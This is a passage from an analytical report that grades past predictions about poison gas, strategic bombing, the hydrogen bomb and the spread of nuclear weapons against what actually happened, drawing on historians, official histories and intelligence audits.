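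Richard Price, also a political scientist, argues that a norm set gas apart from other weapons. Governments had condemned it in 1899, before armies had it, and the 1922 treaty described it as "justly condemned by the general opinion of the civilized world". The promoters of gas may have strengthened the feeling against it. After 1918 American chemical companies and their suppliers campaigned to keep the Chemical Warfare Service, and Schmidt finds that their publicity also frightened the public about gas from the air and made those who wanted a ban more determined. The norm was also practical, because "no gas" was a clear limit that both sides could recognize. However, Italy used gas in Ethiopia despite the protocol, and the paper that stopped Churchill from using gas did not rely on moral or legal arguments. The norm may still have worked indirectly, by making officers reluctant to build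 careers on gas.

Finally, gas may have offered little to an army that wanted to move. Masks had already made it less effective. Haldane thought chlorine and phosgene almost as obsolete as muzzle-loading cannon, useful only against unprotected or surprised troops. Mustard gas was still effective, but it hindered the attacker too. In April 1918 the Germans shelled the French town of Armentières with so much of it that they had to forbid their own troops to enter for a fortnight. The National Interest's *Nothing New* counts chemical weapons among those that people once thought were the future of war but that never proved very effective. However, this explanation mostly covers attackers. A defender wants to make ground impassable, and from 1943 Germany was mostly defending. In 1944 British scientists thought mustard gas had great potential against the Japanese on Pacific islands, where the defenders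 had nowhere to go, but the Allies did not use it there either.

Fear of retaliation probably deterred the use of gas because planners expected to gain little from it. Air forces accepted retaliation against their own cities because they believed that bombing might win the war, but the planners of 1944 expected too little from gas to accept it. Army habits and the treaty helped keep expectations low, since few commanders had spent the interwar years working out how gas might win a campaign.

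### Gas since 1945

The largest use of gas since the First World War fits this pattern. From 1983 Iraq used mustard gas, and later nerve agents, against Iranian troops who had poor protection and little ability to retaliate in kind. In March 1988 its forces gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja and killed several thousand people. By then Iraq was using nerve agents to support major offensives, which is as close as any army since 1918 has come to making gas a normal weapon.

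The Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in 1993 and in effect since 1997, went further than the Geneva Protocol. It bans making and keeping chemical weapons as well as using them, and it set up an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of its stockpile, the last that any member had declared. Scharre and Lamberth rank the modern ban among the most successful arms control agreements, though they acknowledge that some countries have violated it.

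Syria is the clearest of these. A sarin attack near Damascus in August 2013 killed at least several hundred people, and the government then joined the convention and gave up the stocks it declared. International investigators later found that its forces had kept using sarin and chlorine. As in Iraq, the victims had no chemical weapons to retaliate with.

In Ukraine the chemicals are mostly weaker, but armies are using them on a front between two modern forces. In May 2024 the United States accused Russia of using tear gas and chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War. Russia denies it. In November 2024 the OPCW reported finding CS, a tear gas that the convention forbids as a method of warfare, in samples from a Ukrainian trench. It found CS again in 2025, though its reports did not assign blame. In July 2025, Dutch and German intelligence agencies said that Russia's use of chemicals,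 including chloropicrin, was growing. Soldiers use these agents to drive the other side out of dugouts so that drones or guns can kill them in the open. The front moves slowly, as the Western Front did in 1915–18, so an army loses less if its gas hinders its own advance. Ukraine has no chemical arsenal to retaliate with.

### The grades

The claim that *gas will be used in the next great war* rests on Fries and West, who called its use "certain", and on Haldane, who wrote "almost certainly". They were writing about a war between modern armies in which their own countries would fight. When that war came, neither Britain and the United States nor their European enemies fought it with gas, so as a claim about use it **failed**. The grade is closer than it looks because Japan used gas in China, and its war there merged into the world war. A reader who takes "the next great war" literally can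 fairly say that the claim held in part. Italy's use of gas in Ethiopia does not change the grade, because that invasion was not a great war. It matters only for the looser claim that some army would use gas again somewhere, which held.

Wilkinson's forecast for the cities reads as a warning, so it belongs in the separate tally. It too proved wrong. Her government handed out masks and kept gas for retaliation, but it is hard to say whether those measures saved London, since Haldane's figures suggest that an enemy with a limited number of bombers would have done better to load them with explosives.

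*Gas will become a normal and decisive weapon* is a dominance claim that comes mainly from Fries. He expected every branch of the forces to use gas and predicted that chemicals and tanks together would decide the next war. The claim **failed**, even if gas use in China and Ethiopia counts. Italy also had aircraft and artillery that Ethiopia could not match, so gas was at most one advantage among several. Japan used gas in China for years and did not win.

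## Strategic bombing

The governments that kept their gas in store during the Second World War bombed each other's cities for most of it. Strategic bombing means attacking cities, factories and railways far behind the front to weaken a country's ability or will to fight. Before the war, people made three claims about it, often together: that air forces would bomb cities, that no defence could stop the bombers, and that bombing would break a nation within weeks. The first is a use claim and the other two are dominance claims. They turned out differently, so each needs its own grade.

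### Baldwin, Douhet and the Air Corps school

Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister and a senior member of Britain's coalition government, made the most famous claim that bombers could not be stopped on 10 November 1932, at the end of a House of Commons debate on disarmament. Hansard records him saying that no power on earth could protect the man in the street from bombing, and that "the bomber will always get through". He expected that in the next war enemy bombers could reach any town in range of their aerodromes within five minutes. He said the only defence was to kill more women and children more quickly than the enemy did.

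Baldwin doubted that treaties would help. He argued that a ban on bombing civilians could not work while munitions factories stood among their homes. If governments limited the size of aeroplanes, he said, scientists would invent a powerful bomb the size of a walnut, and if they abolished air forces, airliners could carry the bombs. He added, "We have never known mankind go back on a new invention." Yet minutes later he said he knew of at least three inventions, proposed for the last war, that nobody had used. The two statements are consistent only if "going back" means giving up something already in wide use.

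Baldwin wanted governments to take air disarmament seriously. According to the introduction to his *The Air Threat* (1932), a reprint of the speech, promoters of air power often misread his motive and borrowed his words to present the bomber as a war-winning weapon. British newspapers seldom quoted the phrase during the 1930s, according to Airminded's *It's that quote again — II* (2019), so much of its fame probably came later. Baldwin also said that the next war would wipe out European civilisation unless the younger generation turned against the bomber. Because of that condition, his statement is a warning and belongs in the separate tally. The warning proved wrong, since nobody gave up the bomber and European civilisation survived the war.

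Douhet, the Italian air theorist, made the third claim most clearly. Baldwin asked only whose morale would break first, but Douhet predicted in *The Command of the Air* (1921) that people in bombed cities would rise up and demand peace before their army and navy had time to mobilise.

American officers developed their own version at the Air Corps Tactical School, which trained the US Army's airmen. Its instructors taught that heavily armed bombers flying in formation could fight their way to a target in daylight without fighter escorts. They also taught that destroying a few vital industries would then bring down the enemy's economy. The political scientist Robert Pape, in *Hammer and Anvil* (2022), says the school's real target was the will of the civilian population and that it recommended the same strategy against any enemy. Claire Chennault, who taught fighter tactics there, argued that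 fighters could stop bombers, but lost the argument.

The claim that *air forces will bomb cities in the next war* **held**. Germany bombed Warsaw in September 1939 and Rotterdam in May 1940, and the British and Americans later wrecked most of Germany's large cities. Baldwin was wrong only about the speed, since Germany did not begin mass attacks on London until a year into the war.

### Why the defence looked hopeless in 1932

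Baldwin supported the second claim with a calculation. Bombers would fly at 20,000 feet or higher, so the defenders of a town would have to search tens or hundreds of cubic miles of air, perhaps full of cloud. For London, whose built-up area covered about 750 square miles, the same calculation gives roughly 2,800 cubic miles up to 20,000 feet. Fighters could stay up for only a couple of hours, so guarding that space without warning of a raid would have required relays of aircraft day and night.

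The main difficulty for air defence was getting enough warning. Defenders had to see or hear an aircraft, which gave them a few minutes, and a fighter of the time needed longer than that to climb to the bombers' height. Even at that height, it might not catch them. The Royal Air Force's Hawker Hart, a light bomber that entered service in 1930, was faster than the force's standard fighter, the Bristol Bulldog. Baldwin was roughly right when he said in 1932 that no expert in Europe would claim that the defence could work.

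Within eight years both conditions had changed. Designers used the methods that had made bombers fast to build faster fighters. The Hurricane and Spitfire, monoplanes with powerful engines, flew at well over 300 miles an hour, while German bombers managed about 250. Britain also built a chain of radar stations that could detect a high-flying formation about a hundred miles away. A raid at 250 miles an hour took 24 minutes to cover that distance, and a Spitfire could climb to 20,000 feet in under ten. Baldwin had assumed that the defenders would not know where to look, but with radar, controllers could keep fighters on the ground until a raid appeared and then direct them to it.

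Hugh Dowding, who led the RAF's Fighter Command, was one of the few senior officers who had expected the defence to recover. In the summer of 1940 his squadrons shot down so many bombers that the Germans moved most of their attacks to the night. Baldwin's claim remained true at night for a while, because coastal radar could not bring a fighter close enough for its pilot to see the target. Douglas, who took over the command from Dowding in November 1940, recalled in *Air Operations by Fighter Command* (1948) that the night bomber was then the most urgent problem facing the air defences.

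### Fifty casualties per ton

The British government tried to calculate how many people the bombers would kill. According to *The Expected Attack* (1950) by Richard Titmuss, the official historian of Britain's wartime social services, the Air Staff, which planned for the RAF, started from the German raids on London in 1917 and 1918. Sixteen night raids had killed 270 people and injured 818, and the Air Staff estimated that the Germans had dropped 21 tons of bombs. That is 52 casualties per ton, which the Air Staff rounded to 50 in 1924. It assumed that a third of the casualties would die.

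The figure of 50 casualties per ton was a thin basis for a national plan, as Titmuss's *The Expected Consequences* (1950) explains. More than 40% of the casualties came from two raids. The casualty total also included 130 people hit by British anti-aircraft shells and 28 hurt or killed in a rush for a shelter. Another official history put the tonnage higher, at about 24.5 tons. With that tonnage and without those 158 people, the rate falls to about 38. The rate for the whole country over the whole war had been only 16. But 50 was easy to remember, and by 1937 most senior officials in the civil departments no longer knew where it came from.

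Meanwhile the expected weight of attack kept growing. In 1922 Lord Balfour spoke of 75 tons a day on London. The Air Staff's figure for the heaviest day was 150 tons in 1934 and 644 tons in 1937, when it added that the Germans might attempt 3,500 tons in the first 24 hours. Officials multiplied each new tonnage by 50. In 1937 the Committee of Imperial Defence assumed an attack lasting sixty days, with 600,000 people killed and 1,200,000 injured. At 50 casualties per ton, that total implies 36,000 tons of bombs, or 600 tons a day:

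600 tons × 60 days × 50 casualties = 1,800,000 casualties, of whom a third, or 600,000, would die.

Government departments based their plans on such figures. The Home Office considered mass burials and burning bodies in lime, since coffins would have required 20 million square feet of timber a month. In April 1939 the Ministry of Health sent out a million burial forms.

Evidence from Spain at first made the estimate less accurate. In late 1938 officials raised it to 72 casualties per ton, because 42 tons dropped on Barcelona that March had reportedly caused 3,000 casualties. About six months later they received figures for almost the whole war in Barcelona, which gave only 17 per ton. Titmuss could not tell whether the planners in all the ministries ever saw these figures.

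Titmuss compared the forecasts with events in *Arithmetic of Stress*, another chapter of the same history.

| | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Casualties per ton in large cities | 50, later 72 | 15 to 20 in night raids |
| Deaths per ton in London | About 17 | 3.7 (January to May 1941) |
| Bombs on London | Nearly 10,000 tons in two weeks | Less than that from piloted aircraft in the whole war |
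| Deaths from bombing | 600,000 in 60 days | About 60,000 in the whole war |
| Houses destroyed | At least 500,000 in the first year | About 222,000 in the whole war |

Over the whole war, about 71,000 tons of bombs fell on the United Kingdom and caused some 295,000 casualties, or about 4 per ton. That is a twelfth of the forecast rate, but many of those bombs fell on open country, so London is a fairer comparison. The rate there was about 16 per ton, which means the planners had overestimated casualties per ton about threefold. They had overestimated deaths per ton by more, about 4.5 times, because a smaller share of the casualties died than they had assumed. At the actual number of deaths per ton, 36,000 tons dropped on London would have killed about 133,000 people. The planners' other large error was expecting Germany to drop so many bombs so quickly.

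Precautions explain part of the gap, as with the millennium bug. The government had moved many children out of the cities and provided shelters. The war's first year also passed without mass raids. Titmuss thought the gap was too wide for technical explanations alone, and he also blamed uncritical use of old figures, a lack of research on explosives and an exaggerated idea of German strength.

The planners did underestimate how many houses each ton of bombs would damage. In London and other large cities, about 35 people lost their homes, at least temporarily, for every civilian killed. Officials had prepared large numbers of hospital beds and burial forms, but homelessness took them almost completely by surprise, as The Spectator (1950) noted in its review of Titmuss's history.

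They were also wrong about panic. In 1938, eighteen psychiatrists told the Ministry of Health that mental casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one. By the government's figures, that meant three or four million cases in six months. The police wanted 17,000 soldiers to control the crowds leaving London. Titmuss wrote that events in 1940 seemed to refute these fears emphatically, though he thought the result might have been less clear if the attack had come as early and as heavily as planners expected.

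### Getting through and hitting the target

British bombers got through to Germany in 1940 and 1941, but few of them hit much. Some carried cameras that took a picture when the bombs fell, and David Bensusan-Butt, a civil servant, compared 633 of these photographs from June and July 1941 with the crews' reports. Of the aircraft recorded as attacking their target, only one in three had come within five miles of it. Over the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, only one in ten had. A circle with a five-mile radius covers about 79 square miles, so even the aircraft that came that close may have hit nothing useful. The figures also left out crews who did not claim to have attacked.

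Senior RAF officers disputed the statistics. Their own staff then calculated that 4,000 bombers could destroy 43 German towns, and Sir Charles Portal, the head of the RAF, thought such a force could win the war in six months. Britain never assembled 4,000 bombers, so the claim was never tested. Its bombers began attacking whole cities, partly because they could not find anything smaller at night. Better navigation aids later made the bombers much more accurate.

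The Americans still attacked by day, when they could see their targets but were also visible to German fighters. On 17 August 1943, 200 bombers attacked the ball-bearing plants at Schweinfurt and 36 did not return, a loss of 18%. On 14 October, 228 bombers attacked the plants again. According to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945), 62 of those were lost and 138 damaged.

American crews at that time could go home after 25 missions. If each raid destroys 5% of the bombers, a crew's chance of surviving 25 raids is 0.95 to the 25th power, or about 28%. If each raid destroys 20%, the chance is 0.80 to the 25th power, or about 0.4%. At that rate, the force would also lose nearly half its aircraft in three raids unless factories and flying schools replaced the losses. The campaign could therefore collapse even if four out of five bombers got through every time.

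After October 1943 the Americans stopped sending bombers deep into Germany without escort. They resumed deep raids in early 1944, when the long-range P-51 fighter could escort the bombers. Commanders soon told the escorts to seek out German fighters instead of only guarding the bombers, and by the spring the German air force could no longer mount an effective defence. Bombers now got through because Allied fighters had won control of the air, which the Air Corps school had thought unnecessary.

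Britain's Bomber Command lost 8,325 aircraft on 364,514 sorties, a loss rate of 2.3%. At that rate about half the crews would complete a standard tour of 30 operations. Between November 1943 and March 1944 the rate over Germany averaged 5.1%, and at that rate only about a fifth would complete a tour. By the end of the war 55,573 of roughly 125,000 aircrew had died.

The claim that *the bomber will always get through* **held in part**. No large city within range escaped bombing altogether, and on most raids most of the bombers arrived. But German bombers could not keep up daylight attacks on Britain in 1940, nor could American bombers keep up deep daylight attacks on Germany in 1943. A stricter grader could call the claim a failure, because defences did blunt the weapon. Three months after Hiroshima, General Curtis LeMay, who had led the American bombing of Japan, made the safer claim that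 no air attack "can be completely stopped", which was alarming enough once a single aircraft could destroy a city.

### What bombing did to Germany

In November 1944 the American government set up the Strategic Bombing Survey to find out what the campaign had achieved. Its teams followed the armies into Germany, inspected several hundred plants and cities, collected production records and interrogated thousands of Germans, including most of the surviving leaders. To study morale, they tried to question a cross-section of people in western and southern Germany. They could not reach targets in territory held by the Soviet Union. The survey drew on German records made at the time, so it did not have to rely on pilots' claims.

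The United States Strategic Bombing Survey found that the raids on cities before the autumn of 1944 had little effect on war production. Germany accepted 15,596 new military aircraft in 1942 and 39,807 in 1944, despite heavy raids on its aircraft factories. Ball-bearing production at Schweinfurt fell to 35% of its earlier level after the first raid, but the Germans used stocks, substituted other bearings and spread the machines among many sites, and the survey found no measurable effect on essential war production. German industry had spare capacity because many factories had been working a single shift, and machine tools often survived when factory roofs collapsed. Allied aircraft dropped about 150,700 tons on Germany in 1943, more than four times the weight that British planners had imagined falling on Britain in sixty days.

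The survey found that bombing lowered morale. People lost faith in victory and in their leaders, and most of all they wanted the war to end. But workers mostly kept working. In 1944 the police arrested about one German in a thousand for a political offence, and the survey concluded that people who would have voted to stop the war had no way to do so. Douhet had treated despair and revolt as nearly the same thing, but under a police state Germans despaired without revolting.

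The raids on Hamburg in July and August 1943 came closest to what he had predicted. They destroyed about a third of the city's houses and killed some 40,000 people, many of them in a firestorm. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, told Hitler that more attacks like these might end the war quickly. But the RAF could not repeat the shock, and the war lasted another 21 months.

### The case that bombing mattered

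The same survey concluded that Allied air power was "decisive in the war in Western Europe". Its strongest evidence is the attack on German oil production. Germany made most of its aviation fuel in synthetic plants, which were too large and complex to move. Their output of aviation gasoline fell from 175,000 tons in April 1944 to 5,000 tons in September. Repair crews repeatedly restarted production at Leuna, the largest plant, and the Allies bombed it 22 times. Fuel shortages reduced German pilots' training, and in early 1945 the Russians overran a force of 1,200 tanks that had no gasoline.

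Attacks on railways and canals did even more damage to the economy. The number of freight cars loaded each week fell from about 900,000 in August 1944 to 214,000 in early March 1945, and factories ran out of coal. Bombing also forced Germany to keep thousands of anti-aircraft guns and many of its fighters at home, away from the Russian front. Henry Tizard, a British scientist who opposed the plan to bomb working-class housing, acknowledged this benefit but thought a much smaller campaign could have achieved it.

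These results contradict the view that bombing achieved nothing, but they give little support to the third claim. They came in the war's fifth and sixth years, after the Allies had won control of the air and while large armies were attacking Germany from both sides. The decisive targets were fuel and transport, which armies need, rather than civilian morale.

Japan is a harder case. From March 1945 American bombers burned most of its large cities, then destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with atomic bombs on 6 and 9 August. Japan announced its surrender on 15 August, before any invasion of its main islands, which makes it a good example for anyone who believes that bombing can end a war. But Japan had been fighting the United States for more than three years and had lost most of its navy, and American submarines and mines had cut off most of its imports. The Soviet Union also declared war on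 it on 8 August. Historians still dispute how much each of these factors contributed to the surrender.

The claim that bombing would break a nation within weeks proved wrong. Britain endured months of heavy raids, and Germany endured years. Japan may have surrendered because of bombing, but only at the end of a long war and after losing on almost every front.

### Bombing to force concessions

Air forces still held this hope after 1945, though usually with the smaller aim of making another government concede a demand. Pape's *Bombing to Win* (1996) tests the hope against strategic air campaigns from the First World War to the 1991 Gulf War. He puts the number of campaigns at forty in his later article, and he examined five of them closely. For each he asked whether the target accepted the attacker's demands and how much air power contributed compared with armies and navies.

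Pape distinguishes punishment, hurting civilians or the economy until the government gives in, from denial, convincing the government that its military plan will fail. He found that punishment was "rarely, if ever, effective" and that denial accounted for most successes. In his Vietnam comparison, American bombing of the North from 1965 to 1968 failed to stop the insurgency in the South. The 1972 bombing killed fewer civilians and did less economic damage, yet the North accepted a settlement that lasted several years. By then the North had switched from guerrilla war to a conventional invasion, with supply lines and massed troops that aircraft could attack. In South Vietnam, bombing civilian areas shifted local control towards the insurgents.

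Horowitz and Reiter (2001), in *When Does Aerial Bombing Work?*, used a statistical model to find which conditions went with success in every attempt at coercion from the air between 1917 and 1999. Targets with greater military vulnerability were more likely to give way. Greater civilian vulnerability made no difference, and demands for a change of leadership made success less likely. The Dish's *How Effective Is Air Power?* (2013) reports their count as 19 successes in 53 cases, or 36%. This is a generous measure of what bombing does, because it includes governments that gave way to a threat before any bombs fell. It also covers only the cases in which attackers chose to try coercion.

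Kosovo in 1999 is the best case for victory from the air alone. Byman and Waxman recount in *Kosovo and the Great Air Power Debate* that the Serbian leader Slobodan Milosevic gave in after 78 days of NATO bombing, and that many people called this a turning point in the history of air power. Pape allows that this may be the one case in a century when punishing civilians worked. But he thinks Milosevic more likely gave in because he feared an invasion, since NATO had put more than 35,000 combat troops on Kosovo's borders and was widening supply roads in Albania. Even if bombing alone was enough, eleven weeks was a long time for an overwhelmingly superior alliance to take against a small country.

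More recent campaigns have relied heavily on missiles and drones as well as aircraft. In October 2022 Russia began a sustained attack on Ukraine's power stations and electricity grid, causing long blackouts that winter. Russia renewed its strikes on the grid in March 2024, and blackouts returned and continued into the following winter, but the Ukrainian government fought on. In June 2025 Israel bombed Iran for twelve days, and American bombers joined in to strike nuclear sites. Iran's air defences failed, much as Baldwin would have expected. Iran accepted a ceasefire but did not agree to give up enriching uranium, and its government was still in power when the bombing stopped.

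## The hydrogen bomb and the spread of nuclear weapons

In 1949 American advocates of the hydrogen bomb argued that the Soviet Union would build one whatever the United States did. The Soviet Union tested one in 1955. In the early 1960s President Kennedy and many experts feared that fifteen or twenty countries would have nuclear weapons by the mid-1970s, but nine countries have them today.

### The argument over the "super"

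An atomic bomb gets its energy by splitting heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb, which people in 1949 called the "super", uses an atomic bomb to start fusion in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Deuterium is cheap, so designers can make the explosion bigger by adding more of it. In 1949 nobody had worked out how to ignite it.

The question became urgent when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Five days earlier, an American intelligence report had put the most probable date in mid-1953, according to *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009). At the end of the war, most American atomic scientists had estimated that the Soviet Union would need four or five years, and it took four years and six weeks. But Herbert York, a physicist who ran the Livermore weapons laboratory in the 1950s, recalls in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that many officials had forgotten this estimate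 or never heard it.

That October the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, asked its scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out effort to build the super. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, chaired the group. The advisers thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but none of the eight members present wanted to make it (General Advisory Committee, 1949).

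Six of them asked for an unconditional commitment never to build the bomb, which they thought might become a weapon of genocide. They answered the argument that the Russians might build one by saying that this was far from certain to happen within a decade, and that they did not expect an American programme to deter the Russians from trying. They thought that if the Russians ever used a hydrogen bomb, the United States could retaliate to similar effect with its large stock of atomic bombs.

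The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the United States to renounce the weapon and invite all nations to pledge the same. They thought the pledge could work even without inspectors. The whole committee had concluded that only a full-scale test could show whether a design worked, and Fermi and Rabi considered it highly probable that other countries could detect preparations advanced enough to lead to one. Other countries would therefore probably detect a violation before the violator had a weapon it knew would work.

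In *Development of a “Super” Bomb*, Lilienthal (1949) told President Truman that three of the five commissioners also opposed development. But all five accepted that the Russians knew the basic ideas and could probably develop the bomb about as fast as the Americans.

The hydrogen bomb's advocates relied on the race argument. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) wrote that an American decision to abstain "will not prevent the development of such a weapon elsewhere" and called sole Soviet possession intolerable. Lewis Strauss, one of the two commissioners who favored the bomb, doubted in his *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (1949) that "a government of atheists" would give up the weapon on moral grounds. He added that a Soviet project might already be well along.

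Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, attacked the advisers' reasoning in a letter to Truman, *Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (McMahon) to President Truman*. He asked why they singled out the super if atomic bombs could do the same work, and argued that if it was a new order of weapon, having it would be decisive. The advisers could have replied that once each side can destroy the other's main cities, a weapon can be worse for civilians without being more useful to its owner. McMahon himself noted that Moscow and Leningrad covered only about 120 and 110 square miles, so the Soviet Union offered few targets large enough for a super. He had a better objection to the pledge, which was that detecting a Soviet test would be little comfort if the United States was by then far behind.

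Truman announced on 31 January 1950 that he had told the Atomic Energy Commission to continue work on all atomic weapons, including the "hydrogen or super bomb". He said the work would go on until there was a satisfactory plan for international control (Truman, 1950, *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*).

### Whether the Soviet Union would have abstained

In 1951 Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a way for a small fission explosion to ignite a fusion explosion of almost any size. The United States tested the idea on 1 November 1952 with a device called Mike, which released as much energy as 10 million tons of TNT, about a thousand times as much as the first atomic bombs. On 12 August 1953 the Soviet Union exploded a bomb that got part of its energy from fusion. It was only tens of times as powerful as an ordinary atomic bomb, and York does not count it as a superbomb. In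 November 1955 the Soviet Union tested a true superbomb, which used something like the Teller-Ulam principle.

Both sides in the 1949 debate misjudged when the Soviet Union would have a hydrogen bomb. McMahon warned that Stalin might have one within three years, while the six advisers doubted that the Russians would have one within ten years.

The best witness on Soviet intentions is Andrei Sakharov, a physicist who did much to design the Soviet bombs and later became a dissident. He joined the Soviet work on fusion weapons in 1948, before the American debate began. In his memoirs he wrote that Stalin and his security chief, Lavrenty Beria, already understood what the weapon could do and that nothing would have dissuaded them. He thought they would have taken American restraint for a trick or for weakness, and pressed on either way. According to Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee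 Report on the Building of the H-Bomb*, Oppenheimer later dropped his opposition to the hydrogen bomb largely because he too thought a Soviet one inevitable.

Sakharov's testimony is better evidence about whether the Soviet Union would have built the bomb than about when. The Soviet government ordered a full-scale programme in February 1950, a few weeks after Truman's announcement, so the American decision may have affected the programme's priority.

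York accepted for the sake of argument that the Soviet Union would have ignored American restraint, and asked how much worse off the United States would have been. If the United States had followed its advisers in 1950 and the Soviet Union had still tested its partly thermonuclear bomb in August 1953, the United States would already have had a fission bomb at least as powerful. That bomb, with a yield of 500,000 tons of TNT, was tested in November 1952 as insurance against the super's failure. The Soviet test would have set off an American crash programme with better computers and more data than the real one had in 1950. York estimated that this programme would have produced a superbomb between September 1955 and April 1956.

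In York's worst plausible case, the Soviet Union gets the superbomb in November 1955, as it actually did, and the two countries get it within months of each other. York thought a gap of that size meaningless, because turning a tested device into a large stock of weapons takes years and the United States had more production capacity. In the case he thought most probable, the Soviet superbomb comes years later, because without the Mike test Soviet scientists would not have known that a much better design existed and could not have studied the fallout for clues. Soviet weapon scientists later said they learned nothing useful from the fallout, which weakens his second reason but not his first. York also saw a chance, much less than even, that delay would have let Eisenhower and Khrushchev agree to do without the weapon.

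York was an expert who had come to think the advisers were right, and nobody can test his estimates. But they point to a gap in the 1949 argument for racing. Even if a rival is certain to build a weapon, that is a reason to build it first only if coming second would be a serious disadvantage. York and the advisers thought the disadvantage would be small, because atomic bombs were already enough to deter.

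This report counts the claim that *the Soviet Union will build a hydrogen bomb whatever America does* because the Joint Chiefs said without hedging that American restraint "will not prevent" it. The claim **held** in that the Soviet Union did build the bomb. We can't check whether it would have done so if America had abstained, because America did not, but Sakharov's account makes it likely.

### Kennedy's forecast

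On 21 March 1963 a reporter asked President Kennedy whether he still hoped for a treaty to ban nuclear tests. Kennedy (1963), in *The President's News Conference*, answered that "unless we are successful, there may be 10 nuclear powers instead of 4" by 1970, and "15 or 20" by 1975. He said the prospect haunted him. This is a warning because he said "unless" and "may", so it belongs in the separate tally. Later writers have overstated it. Yusuf, for example, says Kennedy predicted 15 to 25 *new* nuclear states, but Kennedy's totals included the four existing ones.

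Kennedy had been blunter as a candidate. In a debate with Richard Nixon on 13 October 1960, he said there were indications that "10, 15, or 20 nations will have a nuclear capacity" by the end of 1964. He attached no condition to this forecast in the passage reprinted in the Carnegie Endowment's *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation* (2003).

The Pentagon study behind the 1963 warning was a secret memorandum that Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, sent Kennedy that February. According to Yusuf, McNamara thought at least eight more countries might have nuclear weapons within a decade: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, West Germany and Israel. After that the number might grow faster, because he expected the cost of making the weapons to fall to between a half and a fifth of its current level. Eight newcomers would have made twelve nuclear states by 1973, so Kennedy's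 "15 or 20" by 1975 went further than the study's list. Kennedy also left out McNamara's ratings of how much each country wanted the bomb, which were high for China, moderate to high for Israel, moderate for West Germany, and low or unclear for the others.

Of the eight, only China and Israel had the bomb by 1973. India tested a device in 1974, and South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. Sweden, Australia, Japan and West Germany never built any. Other forecasters also expected too many newcomers:

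| Forecast | What it expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Kennedy, 1960 | 10, 15 or 20 states with a nuclear capacity by the end of 1964 | 5 had weapons |
| McNamara, 1963 | At least 8 possible newcomers within a decade | 2 |
| Kennedy, 1963 | Perhaps 10 states by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975 | 6 in 1970, and 7 in 1975 if India counts |
| Leonard Beaton, a British writer on strategy, 1966 | Possibly 32 states by 1995 | 8 |
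| Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), 1975 | 10 more states with the potential and incentives | 2, of which South Africa later disarmed |

The states with nuclear weapons today are the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine inherited Soviet weapons in 1991 and gave them up. Sweden, Switzerland, Argentina, Brazil, South Korea, Taiwan, Libya and several others explored or began weapons programmes and stopped.

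The 1960 statement is the only one of Kennedy's that could count as an inevitability claim, and it is borderline because "there are indications" softens "will". If "capacity" meant having weapons, the statement was wrong. If it meant being able to make them, it might have been nearly right. A National Planning Association study that year listed twelve countries that could each produce a few plutonium weapons within five years. But a debate audience worried about war would have heard a forecast of weapons. As a claim about building weapons, *ten or more nations will have nuclear weapons by the end of 1964* therefore **failed**, though a strict grader would leave it out. The 1963 warning also proved wrong as stated.

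### What the audits found

Yusuf surveyed American intelligence estimates and published work by outside experts from the 1940s to 2007, and compared them with what happened. He found that forecasts of the spread of nuclear weapons were usually far too pessimistic, and that outside experts were more pessimistic than the intelligence agencies. In his view the early forecasters went wrong partly because they treated technology as the driving force and paid too little attention to countries' intent. The American *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 4–3–61* (1961) listed the basic requirements for a bomb as uranium, a way to enrich it or extract plutonium, and the skill to design a weapon, but a country can have all of these and still not want a bomb.

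In 1960 the British politician Denis Healey, later defence secretary, wrote that no country physically able to make atomic weapons had yet "resisted the temptation". Two years later Beaton and John Maddox judged that Canada had been able to build a bomb since 1957, yet it had not built one. They were optimists then, and listed eight of the ten countries they examined as non-nuclear in mood. Two of those eight, India and Israel, later built the bomb. By 1966, after China's first test, Beaton had become one of the gloomiest forecasters.

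Most forecasts were too early or wrong about countries that had not decided whether to build a bomb, and some were too late about countries determined to build one. American intelligence expected the Soviet bomb four years later than it came. In 1962 it thought China's first test might slip several years beyond 1963, but China tested in October 1964. Analysts had expected a plutonium bomb, but China used uranium. Estimates of Soviet arsenals were no more reliable. A 1957 estimate allowed for up to 500 Soviet intercontinental missiles by mid-1961, but the Soviet Union had only four by then. Later estimates greatly exaggerated Soviet missile defences.

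Miller (2021), in *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, rates the intelligence agencies more favorably. He scored close to 200 American assessments, made between 1957 and 1966, of whether particular countries intended to get nuclear weapons, and found close to 80% of the testable ones correct. He counted an assessment as correct if it gave better than even odds to something that happened within the forecast period, or worse than even odds to something that did not. He left out 54 assessments because words like "could" and "might" made them impossible to test. Sherman Kent, who had assigned odds to phrases like "almost certain", headed the board that produced the assessments.

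The figures in the *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”* put the agencies' success rate at about 49% for 1957–58 and 87% for 1960–66. Most assessed countries were not going to build a bomb, so a fair comparison is with a forecaster who answered "no" to every question. That forecaster would have scored about 58% in the 1950s, better than the agencies, and about 64% in the 1960s, much worse. In the later period, 84% of the agencies' predictions that a country *would* seek or get the bomb also proved right, so they had not simply learned to say no.

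The estimates improved most on claims they treated as certain. In 1957–58, 6 of 14 such claims proved true. In 1960–66, 29 of 31 did. The estimates came from the same institution and covered the same subject in both periods.

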